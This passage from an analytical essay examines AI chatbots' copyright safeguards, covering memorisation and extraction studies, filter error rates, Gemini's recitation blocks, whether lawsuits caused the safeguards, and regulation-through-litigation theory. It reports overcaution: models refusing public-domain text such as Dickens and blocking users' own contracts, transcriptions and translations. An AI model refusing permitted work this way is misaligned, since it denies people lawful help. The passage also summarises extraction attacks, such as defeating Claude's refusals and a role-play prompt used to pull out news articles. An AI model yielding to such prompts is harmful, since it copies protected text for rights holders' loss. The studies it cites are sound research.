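GPT-4.1 reproduced much less, about 4 percent of the book, or 3,000 words, and eventually refused to continue. Its safeguards did not prevent copying, but they kept the output far short of a substitute for the novel. This fits OpenAI's claim that its measures work fairly well, though GPT-4.1 is not among the models in the authors' lawsuit.

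The study and the chat logs are compatible, because ordinary users rarely try to extract a book. The 31 copies in 108 million conversations are evidence that ChatGPT's users seldom received the authors' text, and the study is evidence of how much a skilled person could extract from several companies' models. A publisher worried about lost sales would learn more from the logs. The study would be more useful for showing that a model has memorized a book or that a company has overstated its safeguards.

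The study also bears on who is responsible for the copy. Anthropic could blame the person who worked to defeat Claude's refusals. Google and xAI would find that argument harder to make, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 began reproducing the novel as soon as the researchers asked.

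## Lawful requests that the safeguards block

Safeguards overblock when they refuse or filter text that the user may lawfully have. Developers who build products on Google's Gemini have complained that Google's software sometimes cuts the model off while it is summarizing a customer's own legal documents. Yet researchers got three-quarters of a Harry Potter novel out of Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking it to continue from the opening. Overblocking is hard to avoid because a lawful copy and an infringing one often contain the same words.

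### Why lawful requests look like infringing ones

Anyone may copy a work in the public domain, but when copyright expires depends on the country. For older books, US copyright generally lasts 95 years from publication, while EU countries protect a book until 70 years after its author's death. George Orwell published *1984* in 1949 and died in 1950, so Europeans may already copy it, but Americans have to wait until 2045. Agatha Christie's first novel, *The Mysterious Affair at Styles* (1920), is free to copy in the US but not in the EU, where her copyright lasts until the end of 2046.

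A chatbot would need the publication date, the author's date of death and the user's country to determine the copyright status of both novels correctly. It would also need the edition, because Homer's Greek is in the public domain but an English translation published last year may be under copyright.

Whether a short quotation for criticism or study is lawful depends on circumstances outside the quoted words. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) turns EU copyright law into questions for a language model to answer, including questions about the purpose of the quotation, credit to the source, fairness, and whether the public already had access to the work. *LLMs and Memorization* (Mueller, Görge and colleagues, 2024) explains that the quotation must also serve a new text, for example by illustrating a claim or defending an opinion. But students often ask for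 the passage before writing the essay, so the new text doesn't exist yet when the chatbot responds. A fixed limit, such as the fifteen words in Claude's instructions, lets the chatbot respond without answering these questions.

A parody has to copy some of its target so that people recognize it. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about 2 Live Crew's rap version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the US Supreme Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use. A filter that stops an answer at the first line matching an existing song could block such a parody before it reaches the new lyrics. The model would also have to judge whether the new verses comment on the original or only borrow from it, which judges find difficult too. EU law has an exception for pastiche, but Mueller and colleagues note that lawyers haven't agreed on what counts as pastiche.

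Chatbots also can't easily check who owns a text. A novelist who pastes in a chapter for copyediting needs most of it back unchanged, and if the book is in print, the filter's index may include that chapter. She can tell the chatbot that she wrote it, but so can anyone else, and Claude's prompt includes an instruction not to accept such claims about song lyrics. A publisher's license is usually a private contract that the chatbot can't look up.

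Someone who uploads a scanned document for transcription wants every word, so a perfect result looks like regurgitation. A translation changes the words, but a model may still refuse if it classifies the original as copyrighted. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024), a study of machine translation, reports that Claude 3.5 refused to translate supplied text for that reason.

A blind reader who photographs a page and asks a chatbot to read it aloud also needs the whole text. US law lets nonprofit organizations and government agencies that serve people with print disabilities make accessible copies of published works without permission. A reader making a copy for herself would have a good fair use argument. The photograph doesn't show that she is blind, though, and requiring proof would make her disclose her disability to get access to a page that sighted people can read without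 help.

### How often chatbots refuse public-domain text

In *SHIELD*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of mistake together. They used 100 public-domain books, 50 protected books, 100 public-domain poems and the lyrics of 100 protected songs. They tried two prompts for each work, one asking for the text by title and author and the other containing only the first fifty words. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I apologize". The table shows the average refusal rate over the two prompts for six of the eight models. An ideal model would score low on the public-domain works and high on the protected ones.

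| Model | Public-domain books | Protected books | Public-domain poems | Protected lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% | 81% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 0% | 14.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.5% | 3% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 10% | 3.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 49% | 1.5% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 5% | 1.5% | 3% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for public-domain and protected books equally often. In one example, it declined to give the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which Dickens published in 1859, because this would copy "copyrighted material". Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than chance, refusing requests for some public-domain books and no protected ones.

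GPT-4o distinguished the two groups best, though its 49% refusal rate for protected books averages 98% for requests by title and 0% for prompts that supplied only the opening words. Liu and colleagues also tested 20 books that are protected in some countries but not in others. GPT-4o refused 80% of requests for these by title, so it was cautious when a book's status depended on where the user lived.

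Mueller and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 protected and 20 public-domain books, using EU copyright terms. Their prompts imitated users who wanted as much of the original text as possible, for example to write an essay, and some used simple tricks to get around refusals. The researchers labeled at least 260 answers by hand for each model and each group of books. GPT-4 wrongly refused 18% to 19% of the requests for public-domain text, and about 7% of its answers about protected books contained a long copied passage. GPT-3.5 copied long passages in only 1% of its answers about protected books but wrongly refused 35% to 91% of the public-domain requests, though the lower figure probably counts only refusals that mentioned copyright. Some GPT-4 answers gave the correct publication date of a public-domain book but still described the book as protected.

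The same study shows why a single score for copyright compliance can mislead. Mueller and colleagues divided the amount of protected text each model reproduced by the amount of public-domain text it reproduced. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 0.023, but over all the prompts, GPT-4 reproduced about 33,000 characters of the average public-domain book and GPT-3.5 only about 2,700. Alpaca, a small open-weight model, scored slightly better than either because it reproduced very little of anything.

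These models are all out of date now, and no published test appears to score current models on both public-domain and protected text. Newer models may do better. Claude's September 2026 prompt permits lyrics and poems published before 1929, but that is weak evidence of how often Claude provides them.

The best recent evidence on how often chatbots refuse lawful requests to repeat text comes from a study of censorship, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot passages from Wikipedia on 421 topics and asked them to repeat the text, which Wikipedia's license lets anyone copy with credit. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the requests. Those rates cover refusals for any reason, including politically sensitive topics, so refusals over copyright were at most that common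 in this test and may have been much rarer.

### What experimental defenses do to ordinary answers

A safeguard can also worsen the answers a model still gives, which refusal rates don't measure. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark for methods of keeping copyrighted text out of a model's answers. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared three newer types of defense under the same conditions. They trained two small open-weight models on five old novels, including *Dracula*, until the models had memorized many passages, and then treated the novels as if still in copyright.

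The first defense used a second model, trained only on the novels, to lower the probability of words that came from them. On the Llama model, this removed only about a quarter of the verbatim copying and made answers to factual questions slightly worse.

Another defense trained models to prefer refusing over copying passages, while still answering factual questions. It removed almost all verbatim copying by the Llama model and about 60% by the Mistral model. However, after the training, 58% of the Llama model's answers to factual questions got stuck in repetition, up from 8%. For the Mistral model, the share was 10% before the training and 10% to 14% after.

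The third defense was a classifier that examined the model's internal activity before it answered and substituted a refusal if it detected a request for a protected book. It blocked 87% of attempts to continue a passage, but also 16% of factual questions such as "Who is Jonathan Harker?" (He is the young lawyer who visits Dracula's castle.)

The classifier also blocked 168 of 200 requests to describe a scene from one of the novels. Alshehyari and colleagues counted these as correct blocks because a detailed paraphrase can infringe, but most short plot descriptions don't. When the model had no defense, an automatic similarity test flagged only 10 of its 200 answers as suspiciously close to the book. With the classifier, the test flagged one, so by this measure the classifier blocked about eighteen acceptable answers for every suspicious one. Human reviewers were much stricter, flagging 48%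 of the undefended model's answers in a smaller sample. Even by their standard, roughly half of the blocks were probably unnecessary.

Commercial developers may have better classifiers, and they have not trained their models for twenty rounds on five novels. But the classifier's mistake is natural, because it mostly detected the subject, and a request to discuss *Dracula* has the same subject as a request to recite it.

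### Gemini's recitation block

Google can stop a Gemini answer partway through and give "RECITATION" as the reason. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* explains that the output "may resemble certain data". An older Google Cloud reference page gives the cause as "unauthorized citations". Neither page specifies how much text triggers a block or what Google compares the answer with.

Developers have reported blocks on material that their users supplied. *finishReason*, a post by Daniel on Google's developer forum, describes a legal assistant that uses a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash to analyze contracts, leases, and police and court reports. The blocks were becoming more common. In one case, the prompt contained about 256,000 tokens of documents, and the answer stopped after 347 tokens with an error message warning that the text might resemble "existing copyrighted works".

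In *Encountering the finishReason*, another developer was using Gemini to extract text from documents the company had permission to use. The developer explained this in the prompt and described the job as mechanical text recognition, but the blocks continued. Sometimes Gemini supplied a link to a web page with the same text.

A third complaint concerned public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, a developer who had already processed thousands of these documents found that Gemini had begun to stop, citing a patent application as the source. In *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, users of older Gemini versions also reported blocks when it reorganized code they had pasted in and when it transcribed noisy audio, where a long run of "na na na" seemed to trigger the check. Another user reported a block on a translation in *Is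 there a workaround for the 'Recitation' response?*.

In many cases where the safeguards block a lawful request, the software may have found a real match. Standard clauses in a lease appear on thousands of websites, and a patent application may quote an FDA document. A match shows only that the same words exist elsewhere, not who owns them or whether the user may copy them.

Google advises developers to make the prompt as unusual as possible and to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. This is reasonable advice for generating a new story, but a higher temperature adds mistakes to a transcript. At temperature one, if the correct token has a 99.9% chance at each step, a 1,000-token page will contain about one random error, which could be an incorrect rent figure in a lease.

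Forum users also suggest sending the same prompt again, since the model's output varies randomly and a new response may avoid the block. This worked for some developers but not for others. One who was transcribing public audio reported in *Recitation Error Issue w/ Audio* that repeated attempts on the same file all failed. According to several replies, developers can't switch the check off.

Google gives users more control over code. According to Google Cloud, users of its programming assistant, Gemini Code Assist, can choose whether to block suggestions that match cited sources. Google also accepts some responsibility for copyright claims against customers of certain Gemini products, so it has a reason to keep a filter on even when a customer is willing to take the risk.

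These help forum reports show that the check has stopped several types of lawful work across more than one generation of Gemini. They don't show how often this happens, because people post when something breaks and the total number of requests is unknown.

A developer could reduce the problem by comparing the answer with the user's prompt as well as the index, and allowing any match that the user supplied. Daniel's customers already have their leases, so repeating a clause gives them nothing new. This would be harder with photographs and audio, because the software has no text to compare until the model has transcribed them. The exception would also let someone transcribe a pirated book, although they would already have it.

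### Ten lawful answers for each infringing one

A filter that rarely makes mistakes can still block more lawful answers than infringing ones, because infringing answers are so uncommon. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 would lead a chatbot to regurgitate protected text unlawfully, and that the filter catches every such answer but wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 of the others. Out of a million requests:

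- 100 would produce infringing text, and the filter stops all of them.
- 999,900 would not, and the filter stops about 1,000 of them.

A filter that allows 99.9% of lawful answers can still block more lawful answers than infringing ones. If 100 of every million answers are infringing, the filter blocks about 1,000 lawful answers. That is about ten for each infringing answer it blocks if it catches all 100, and about 12.5 if it catches only 80.

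In general, if *p* is the share of requests that would infringe, *f* the share of lawful answers that the filter wrongly blocks, and *c* the share of infringing answers that it catches, then:

lawful answers lost per infringing answer caught = f(1 − p) / (c × p)

To block only one lawful answer for each infringing one, a filter that catches all infringement would need a false alarm rate about as low as the rate of infringement, or 1 in 10,000 here. The real rate may be lower. OpenAI's expert found one copy of the plaintiffs' news text in about 830,000 ChatGPT conversations. The safeguards were already running, and the count covers only those plaintiffs, so it doesn't give the rate a filter would face. But if that were the rate, a filter with the same 1-in-1,000 false alarm rate would block about 830 lawful answers for each infringing one.

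The errors also fall unevenly on users, because most requests don't call for quoting existing text. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of all requests, and all of these blocks fall on the 1% that lawfully call for existing text, such as a Keats poem, a court ruling or the user's own contract. The filter would then block one in ten of those lawful requests. A literature teacher might find the chatbot unreliable even if its developer, measuring errors over all requests, reported a rate of only 0.1%.

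Filters would block fewer lawful answers for each infringing one they caught if they checked only the requests likely to cause regurgitation. If half of the requests for full song lyrics would infringe, a filter with the same error rate would block one lawful answer for every thousand infringing ones it caught. This supports strict treatment of requests for recent lyrics by title, but gives little reason to apply the same check to everything a chatbot writes.

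### Who bears the cost

Developers can reasonably reply that ten blocked quotations may do less harm than one infringing copy. Someone who can't get a sonnet from Claude can find it with a search engine in a few seconds. A developer whose model outputs a protected song may owe between $750 and $150,000 in statutory damages.

The strength of this reply depends on how often an infringing answer leads to an award. Suppose one in 1,000 does. At $750 per award, the filter saves the developer an average of 75 cents for each infringing answer it stops. If the ten people whose lawful answers it blocked each lose two minutes, they lose twenty minutes in total, which most people would value at more than 75 cents. At $150,000 per award, the filter saves $150 and is probably worth the inconvenience. A developer has to choose without knowing which figure is closer, and it pays the damages while its users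 lose the time.

The reply also assumes that the text is available elsewhere. That is true of a famous poem, but a customer of Daniel's legal assistant can't find a summary of her own lease with a search engine. A songwriter can't look up a parody that the chatbot never finished, and a blind reader may have no other accessible copy of the page. A block may force these people to pay someone, wait, or go without. Blocks can also hurt rights holders, since a novelist may want reviewers to quote her book and certainly wants help editing the next one.

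A developer will notice some of these problems if customers leave for a competitor, and a business that sends Gemini thousands of documents a day can threaten to leave. An individual who gets one unhelpful answer probably won't, and may not know that the refusal was a mistake. The music publishers have a court-ordered procedure for complaining when Anthropic's safeguards let lyrics through, but users have no such procedure when the safeguards block something lawful.

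## Whether the lawsuits caused the safeguards

If the lawsuits caused the safeguards, they are also responsible when the safeguards block lawful requests. But developers began work on several safeguards before anyone sued them. A suit could have led a developer to start a safeguard, strengthen an existing one, keep one it might have dropped, or tell the public about one. There is little evidence that suits led developers to start the main safeguards, and somewhat better evidence that suits led them to strengthen safeguards. The only clear effects of the suits are the promises and disclosures that came out of court orders.

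### Which came first

| Safeguard | When it appeared | Nearest suits | Case that a suit caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deduplication | By 2019 | None until November 2022 | Very weak |
| Copilot's matching filter | 2022 | Programmers sued in November 2022, after the filter existed | Weak |
| ChatGPT's refusal training | Early, with no exact date; improved in 2023 and 2024 | Novelists sued in September 2023, the New York Times in December 2023 | Weak for the start, moderate for the improvements |
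| OpenAI's output filter | Work began in May 2022; running by the second half of 2024 | The same two | Weak for the start, moderate for the later work |
| OpenAI's written rule on lyrics | May 2024 | Music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023; GEMA sued OpenAI in November 2024 | Moderate, through another company's suit |
| Anthropic's lyrics safeguards | "Always", by its own account; strengthened later | Music publishers sued in October 2023 | Unknown for the start, moderate for the strengthening |
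| Anthropic's duty to keep them | January 2025 | The same suit | Certain |

Many of these dates come from the defendants, who have a legal incentive to say that their safeguards came first. An early safeguard supports a fair use defense and counts against willfulness. A safeguard added after a complaint may suggest that the company could have prevented the copying sooner. OpenAI says in its brief against the novelists that it has worked on regurgitation since "the very earliest days" of its GPT models. It dates its deduplication to 2019 at the latest and improvements in its refusal training to 2023 and 2024, but gives no date for its output filter.

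The May 2022 date for the start of work on that filter is more reliable because OpenAI's opponents, the News Plaintiffs, cite it from the testimony of OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco. They use it to argue that OpenAI knew about regurgitation and could search for it, but the date also supports OpenAI's claim that it acted before anyone sued, since the first suit over generative AI came six months later.

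Anthropic has offered less detail. When the music publishers asked for an injunction, it replied that it had "always had guardrails in place" and that any failure was a "bug", according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. The nearly complete copy of "Roar" in the publishers' complaint doesn't disprove Anthropic's claim, but it suggests any safeguard Anthropic had at the time was poor. Anthropic also says it later strengthened its safeguards, and the suit is an obvious reason to do so.

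GitHub's filter existed before the programmers sued. GitHub began listing the sources of matching code in 2023, after the suit, but had previewed that feature in 2022.

### When OpenAI's filter went live

Bloomberg Law reports that the 88 million conversations Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March 2026 date from before OpenAI implemented its filter. ChatGPT must therefore have run without the filter for some time after its release in November 2022. The filter was in place by the second half of 2024, when academic researchers encountered it. The novelists and the Times both sued OpenAI between those dates, so OpenAI may have introduced the filter before, between or after their suits.

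A redacted passage in the news plaintiffs' sanctions motion may show whether the lawsuits caused the safeguards. The motion states that OpenAI had created a filter that could block copyrighted text. It then begins a sentence with "Specifically, after OpenAI was sued," but the rest is redacted. The missing text probably describes a further step, such as turning the filter on or adding the plaintiffs' articles to it. The visible words don't identify the suit, and OpenAI was already a defendant in the Copilot case when it released ChatGPT.

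### Blocking the articles in the Times's complaint

The best outside test of whether a lawsuit changed a model's behavior is from 2024. In *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, Joshua Freeman and colleagues tried to get three groups of Times articles out of commercial models:

- 99 articles from the exhibit to the Times's complaint against OpenAI
- 100 other Times articles published by late December 2022, which the models had probably trained on
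- 90 articles published from July 5, 2024 onward, too late for any of the models to have trained on

They tried three prompts. In the most elaborate, the model had to play a French schoolboy in 2079 who had memorized the Times using a brain implant and had apparently already started reciting the article. The table shows how often a refusal or an output filter stopped the answer.

| Model and prompt | Articles in the complaint | Other older articles | New articles |
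|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simplest prompt | 53% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4, most elaborate prompt | 69% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus, simplest prompt | 73% | 83% | 66% |
| Claude Opus, most elaborate prompt | 36% | 15% | 7% |

GPT-4's safeguards blocked the articles in the complaint about seventeen times as often as other older articles. Freeman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably introduced aggressive filtering in response to the litigation. They had no direct evidence, and the testimony about May 2022 suggests that work on the safeguards began nineteen months before the Times sued.

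The Times's choice of articles could also explain the gap, because it picked ones that GPT-4 reproduced well. Among the answers that GPT-4's safeguards let through, the longest exact match averaged about 70 characters for articles in the complaint and 31 for other older articles. A filter that indexed text the model was likely to reproduce would therefore block articles in the complaint more often, even if OpenAI had never read the complaint.

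Claude's results are a useful check because the Times had not sued Anthropic. With the elaborate prompt, Claude's safeguards also stopped the articles in the complaint more often than other older articles (36% versus 15%). A difference in memorization can apparently produce some gap without a lawsuit. GPT-4's gap was much larger, so the lawsuit may have contributed to it, but the comparison can't show how much because the two companies' safeguards worked differently.

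OpenAI's filter was also not simply a list of Times articles. It blocked parts of *Francesco*, a documentary about the Pope, that no Times article had quoted word for word, but did not block a Times article about Israel's vaccination campaign. Both results fit OpenAI's description of an index built from tests of what the model had memorized.

Some evidence points to stronger safeguards after the suit. The Times reported nearly exact copies of about 2,000 characters, but Freeman and colleagues, working at least six months after the complaint, could not get anything comparable. They suggest that OpenAI may have changed its models in the meantime, or that the Times may have left out a detail of its method, such as a setting or an instruction to the model.

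A fairer test would compare articles named in a lawsuit with equally memorized articles outside it. Nobody appears to have done this with current models. The closest recent equivalent is the January 2026 study that extracted most of a Harry Potter novel from Claude, but it compared different companies' models rather than works inside and outside a suit. Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, was facing copyright suits, yet its Gemini model continued the book when asked, so being sued doesn't reliably predict a refusal.

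### Developers, products and publishers

Freeman and colleagues extracted more memorized news text from Meta's and Mistral's models than from OpenAI's. Meta and Mistral release open-weight models, which come without a filter. Meta's record especially casts doubt on the idea that a lawsuit makes a developer store less protected text. Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta in July 2023. A year later, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose 70B version had memorized far more of the first Harry Potter book than a similar-sized Llama 1 model from before the suit. The newer model trained on much more text, which may explain the increase, but the lawsuit evidently did not prevent it.

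The differences are less clear among products that a company runs itself. In 2024, OpenAI's filter covered its developer interface as well as ChatGPT. Freeman and colleagues detected the filter in the developer interface because, when the model repeated text from the complaint, answers came back unusually slowly or with a note giving the reason they had stopped. OpenAI (2026) says in its brief in the news cases that the same safeguards apply to news and books. But according to *Opinion & Order Re* (Wang, 2026), Monaco could not confirm that OpenAI had tested its filter on conversations from the developer interface, as it had on those from ChatGPT.

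OpenAI also hosts tools that other people have built on ChatGPT. PPC Land reports that the news plaintiffs list some with names such as "Bypass Paywall" and "NYTimesGPT". OpenAI's written rules bar its models from bypassing paywalls, so if these tools work as advertised, the company has enforced its rules less strictly on other people's products than on its own.

If the suit changed Claude's behavior only toward the plaintiffs, Claude should refuse to reproduce lyrics from a Universal song more often than from an equally famous song whose publisher did not sue. No published test appears to have made this comparison. Anthropic's published rule covers all lyrics, regardless of publisher, except those Claude knows to be from before 1929. Anthropic may still have indexed the plaintiffs' songs more thoroughly, since only those publishers can use the complaints procedure in the stipulation.

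A rule that covers all songs is probably easier to apply than one limited to the plaintiffs' songs, because several publishers often share ownership of a song. With such a rule, one suit can also protect songwriters who never joined it, but the suit's effect is harder to detect by comparing songs in the suit with other songs.

### Other reasons to build the same safeguards

Deduplication can be explained without the lawsuits. Katherine Lee and colleagues titled their 2022 paper *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. OpenAI says it mainly judges pretraining by how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Memorizing a repeated paragraph does little to improve those predictions, so a developer interested only in quality would still remove the copies.

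Privacy was another early concern. By 2021 researchers had shown they could extract personal information from a language model's training data, and Ippolito and colleagues presented their 2022 filtering experiments as work on privacy. The same filter can stop a model from reproducing either a person's address or the text of a novel.

Neither reason explains why a chatbot refuses to recite a famous song. The song contains no private information, and the refusal makes the product less useful. Claude 3 Haiku even cited copyright when it refused to quote Dickens. Some developers may want to treat songwriters fairly, but copyright law is the more likely explanation.

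Licensing gave OpenAI a commercial reason to prevent regurgitation. A publisher has less to sell if ChatGPT reproduces its articles without a license. OpenAI already had partnerships with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer. It says it was also negotiating with the Times about showing Times reporting in ChatGPT with attribution, and that the talks continued until December 19, 2023, eight days before the suit. During the talks, the Times mentioned that it had seen regurgitation, and OpenAI says it asked for examples so it could fix the problem but never got them.

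But a threat of litigation can also help a publisher get a license. PPC Land notes that the Times has sued three AI companies and licensed its work to a fourth. A developer negotiating with a newspaper knows it may be sued if the talks fail, so even safeguards built to help secure a license may still be partly due to fear of a lawsuit.

Business customers also worry about being sued, so they want protection from copyright claims. GitHub offers it only if they turn on Copilot's filter, which is better evidence of why companies use the filter than of why GitHub built it.

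### Suits that nobody had filed yet

OpenAI was worried about copyright before anyone sued it over ChatGPT. It had downloaded books from the pirate library LibGen in 2018 and 2019 and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In a September brief, the Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs say that OpenAI deleted those files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns, and that it has never deleted any other training collection. The plaintiffs present this as evidence of guilt. The deletion shows that copyright risk could change OpenAI's conduct before the first complaint, although it was not a safeguard against regurgitation because it removed nothing from the finished models.

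OpenAI had begun work on its filter only a few months earlier. When lawyers asked Monaco who had worked on Project Giraffe, the internal program that produced the filter, he named three colleagues and "various folks from our legal team". Wang's order doesn't establish when OpenAI's lawyers joined or what they did, and they may have been working on users' privacy. Still, their involvement makes it more likely that copyright was one of the reasons for the project.

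The Times later raised its concerns with OpenAI in a letter. The news plaintiffs say OpenAI ran its Project Giraffe tests shortly after that letter, about six months before the Times sued, and that the tests relied on tools for finding the plaintiffs' articles. A general concern for quality or privacy would not explain a search for one newspaper's articles, so the letter is the more likely cause, though the parts of the motion that might confirm this are redacted.

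A suit against one company can also serve as a warning to others. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, included an example of a refusal to reproduce song lyrics. GEMA did not sue OpenAI over lyrics until six months after the spec came out, but music publishers had sued Anthropic seven months before it did. OpenAI may have planned the rule anyway, since it was already training models to refuse requests for copyrighted text.

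Even a developer that nobody has threatened to sue now has a legal reason to limit output, because the Copyright Office treated safeguards as a central fact in its fair use analysis, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The Justice Department has asked Judge Sidney Stein to consider outputs separately from training. If he agrees and OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards, that would suggest it had kept them partly to defend its training. If OpenAI keeps them as strict, the reason could be the remaining risk of lawsuits over particular outputs, or something unrelated to copyright.

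### What the courts added

The stipulation in the music publishers' case is the clearest example of a suit making a safeguard legally binding. It put Anthropic under a court-ordered duty to keep its protections for lyrics and apply them to new models. Anthropic might have done this without the suit, so the suit may not have changed how Claude behaves.

The suits also made OpenAI's filter public. GitHub had to tell customers about its filter because they choose whether to turn it on, but ChatGPT's users can't see or control OpenAI's. In its January 2024 reply to the Times, OpenAI said only that it had "measures in place" against memorization and regurgitation. The news plaintiffs say they first learned the name Project Giraffe in June 2024, when "Giraffe" appeared in a list of search terms attached to an email from OpenAI. They spent almost two more years getting testimony about what it was,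 and OpenAI described the filter's basic design in its September 2026 brief.

Much about the filter is still secret. At his first session of questioning, Monaco could not say whether it included any Times articles or how many tests OpenAI had run on it. He had prepared by reviewing "some metrics related to filter hits", so OpenAI apparently has data on what the filter blocks. Wang's public order does not include those figures, which would help show how much effect the filter has.

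## The theory of regulation through litigation

Regulation through litigation means using lawsuits and settlements to set rules for an industry's future conduct, a job that usually falls to legislatures and agencies. Most lawsuits instead decide who owes what for past conduct. Legal scholars have argued for decades over whether litigation is a good way to make rules. Economists ask whether the threat of damages leads companies to take the right amount of care.

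### The tobacco settlement and its critics

American smokers sued cigarette companies for decades and lost. In the mid-1990s, state attorneys general began suing to recover what their states had spent on treating smokers. According to *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010), the companies had not lost any of these cases when they settled with 46 states in November 1998. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, on top of $36.8 billion they had promised four other states.

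The payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so they work like a tax of about 33 cents a pack for 2004 to 2007. The companies also accepted restrictions on their business that had little to do with the conduct the states had sued over. A small group of attorneys general negotiated the deal with the companies in secret. No legislature voted on the tax, no agency invited comments on the restrictions, and nobody represented smokers.

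The economist W. Kip Viscusi had already edited a book on such cases, *Regulation through Litigation* (2002), which covers guns, lead paint and breast implants as well as tobacco. According to the publisher's description, policies negotiated under threat of a lawsuit always involve less public input and accountability than government regulation, and nothing ensures that they serve society.

Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2008), in *Regulation by Litigation*, see no public benefit in regulating through litigation, because a legislature or agency could have adopted the same rules openly. They also argue that judges examine settlements less closely than contested cases, partly because nobody in court is there to criticize the terms.

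Their main example is a 1998 action by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) against makers of truck engines. The EPA wanted lower emissions, but Congress had required each set of engine standards to last at least three model years, and the agency had just issued a set. It therefore sued every company making these engines in the United States over software it had known about for years. It also said it would not approve the next year's engines if they contained the software. By their account, the EPA used the suit to get around a limit Congress had placed on it.

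The objection that a legislature could have acted is less convincing if the legislature had refused to. Luff (2015) describes the tobacco suits as a response to failure by Congress, which had exempted tobacco from several health laws and still subsidized tobacco farmers. Viscusi and Hersch, though critical of the settlement, say that Congress's failed attempts to resolve the states' suits eventually led to the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes.

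The agreement between the music publishers and Anthropic resembles these settlements in some ways. The parties wrote a rule for models that did not yet exist, and users had no say in it. But Morriss and colleagues think regulation by litigation works only if the suits cover nearly a whole industry, because otherwise companies outside the settlement can undercut those inside it. They say new cigarette makers did this, although Viscusi and Hersch note that states had to pass laws making newcomers pay too. Anthropic's stipulation doesn't bind its competitors. An appeals court ruling on fair use would affect far more developers, because lower courts in that region would have to follow it.

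The complaint about bypassing legislatures is also weaker for copyright than for tobacco, because Congress wrote the Copyright Act, gave owners the right to sue and set the range of statutory damages. *Legislating for Litigation*, an article in the California Law Review, examines how lawmakers rely on private suits to carry out policy. But Congress never decided whether a chatbot may quote one line of a song, or how often a filter may fail, so publishers, developers and judges are now deciding those questions. The article also recounts another old criticism that applies here, that judges who lack expertise and rule on one dispute at a time make worse policy than an agency would.

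### What lawsuits bring to light

Defenders of these suits value them for what they reveal and for the reforms they prompt. The law professor Timothy Lytton studied suits against the Catholic Church by people whom priests had sexually abused. In *Clergy Sexual Abuse Litigation*, he credits the suits with bringing the scandal to light. They also led people to see the abuse not just as crimes by individual priests for the police to handle, but as a reason to reform the dioceses that had moved those priests from parish to parish. Church leaders, law enforcement and state governments then took up the problem.

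Lytton extended the argument to lawsuits against gun makers and over climate change. *Using Tort Litigation to Enhance Regulatory Policymaking* (2008) treats litigation as one of several policy tools, more effective in some contexts than in others. On this view, a suit can be useful even if the plaintiff loses, because it gives regulators something to act on.

The case against OpenAI fits part of this account. OpenAI had told the public that regurgitation was rare, and the plaintiffs' demands for evidence produced counts that no agency had requested, drawn from millions of real conversations. But the parties wanted those counts to win a case about particular newspapers and novels, so the parties didn't measure how often the safeguards blocked lawful requests. Much of the evidence is also still under seal, which makes it less useful to a regulator than a public report would be.

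In *Using Litigation to Make Public Health Policy*, Lytton argues that critics and defenders of regulation through litigation both need more evidence to prove their case. He also argues that both judge civil courts by ideals from constitutional law that don't suit those courts.

### Shavell's comparison

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked when society should rely on liability, meaning the duty to pay for harm, and when on safety regulation. He compared the two on four points.

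Liability works better than regulation where companies understand their own risks better than officials do, because it lets each company choose its own precautions. A developer can test its model for memorized songs far more easily than an agency can. Victims may also know things that officials don't. A music publisher, for example, will recognize its own lyrics at once.

Liability works poorly against companies that can do more harm than they can pay for. A startup with $1 million has little reason to fear a $30 million award more than a $1 million one, because either would take everything it has. This matters less for OpenAI or Google than for a small group that releases an open-weight model.

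Those who cause harm can escape a lawsuit when the harm is hard to trace or spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing. Chatbot conversations are private, so a songwriter who loses a few cents when a chatbot reproduces a lyric will probably never find out.

Regulation has administrative costs even when nothing goes wrong, because an agency still has to inspect companies. Courts are needed only after harm occurs, but each case is expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that reaches a victim.

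Shavell concluded in 1984 that societies had mostly been sensible in using liability for ordinary accidents and regulation for serious threats to health and the environment.

Shavell had worked out the reasoning mathematically a year earlier in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In the model, a regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Safer companies then take more care than they should, and more dangerous ones take too little. Liability lets care vary with the danger, but all companies take too little care if they may escape suit or be unable to pay.

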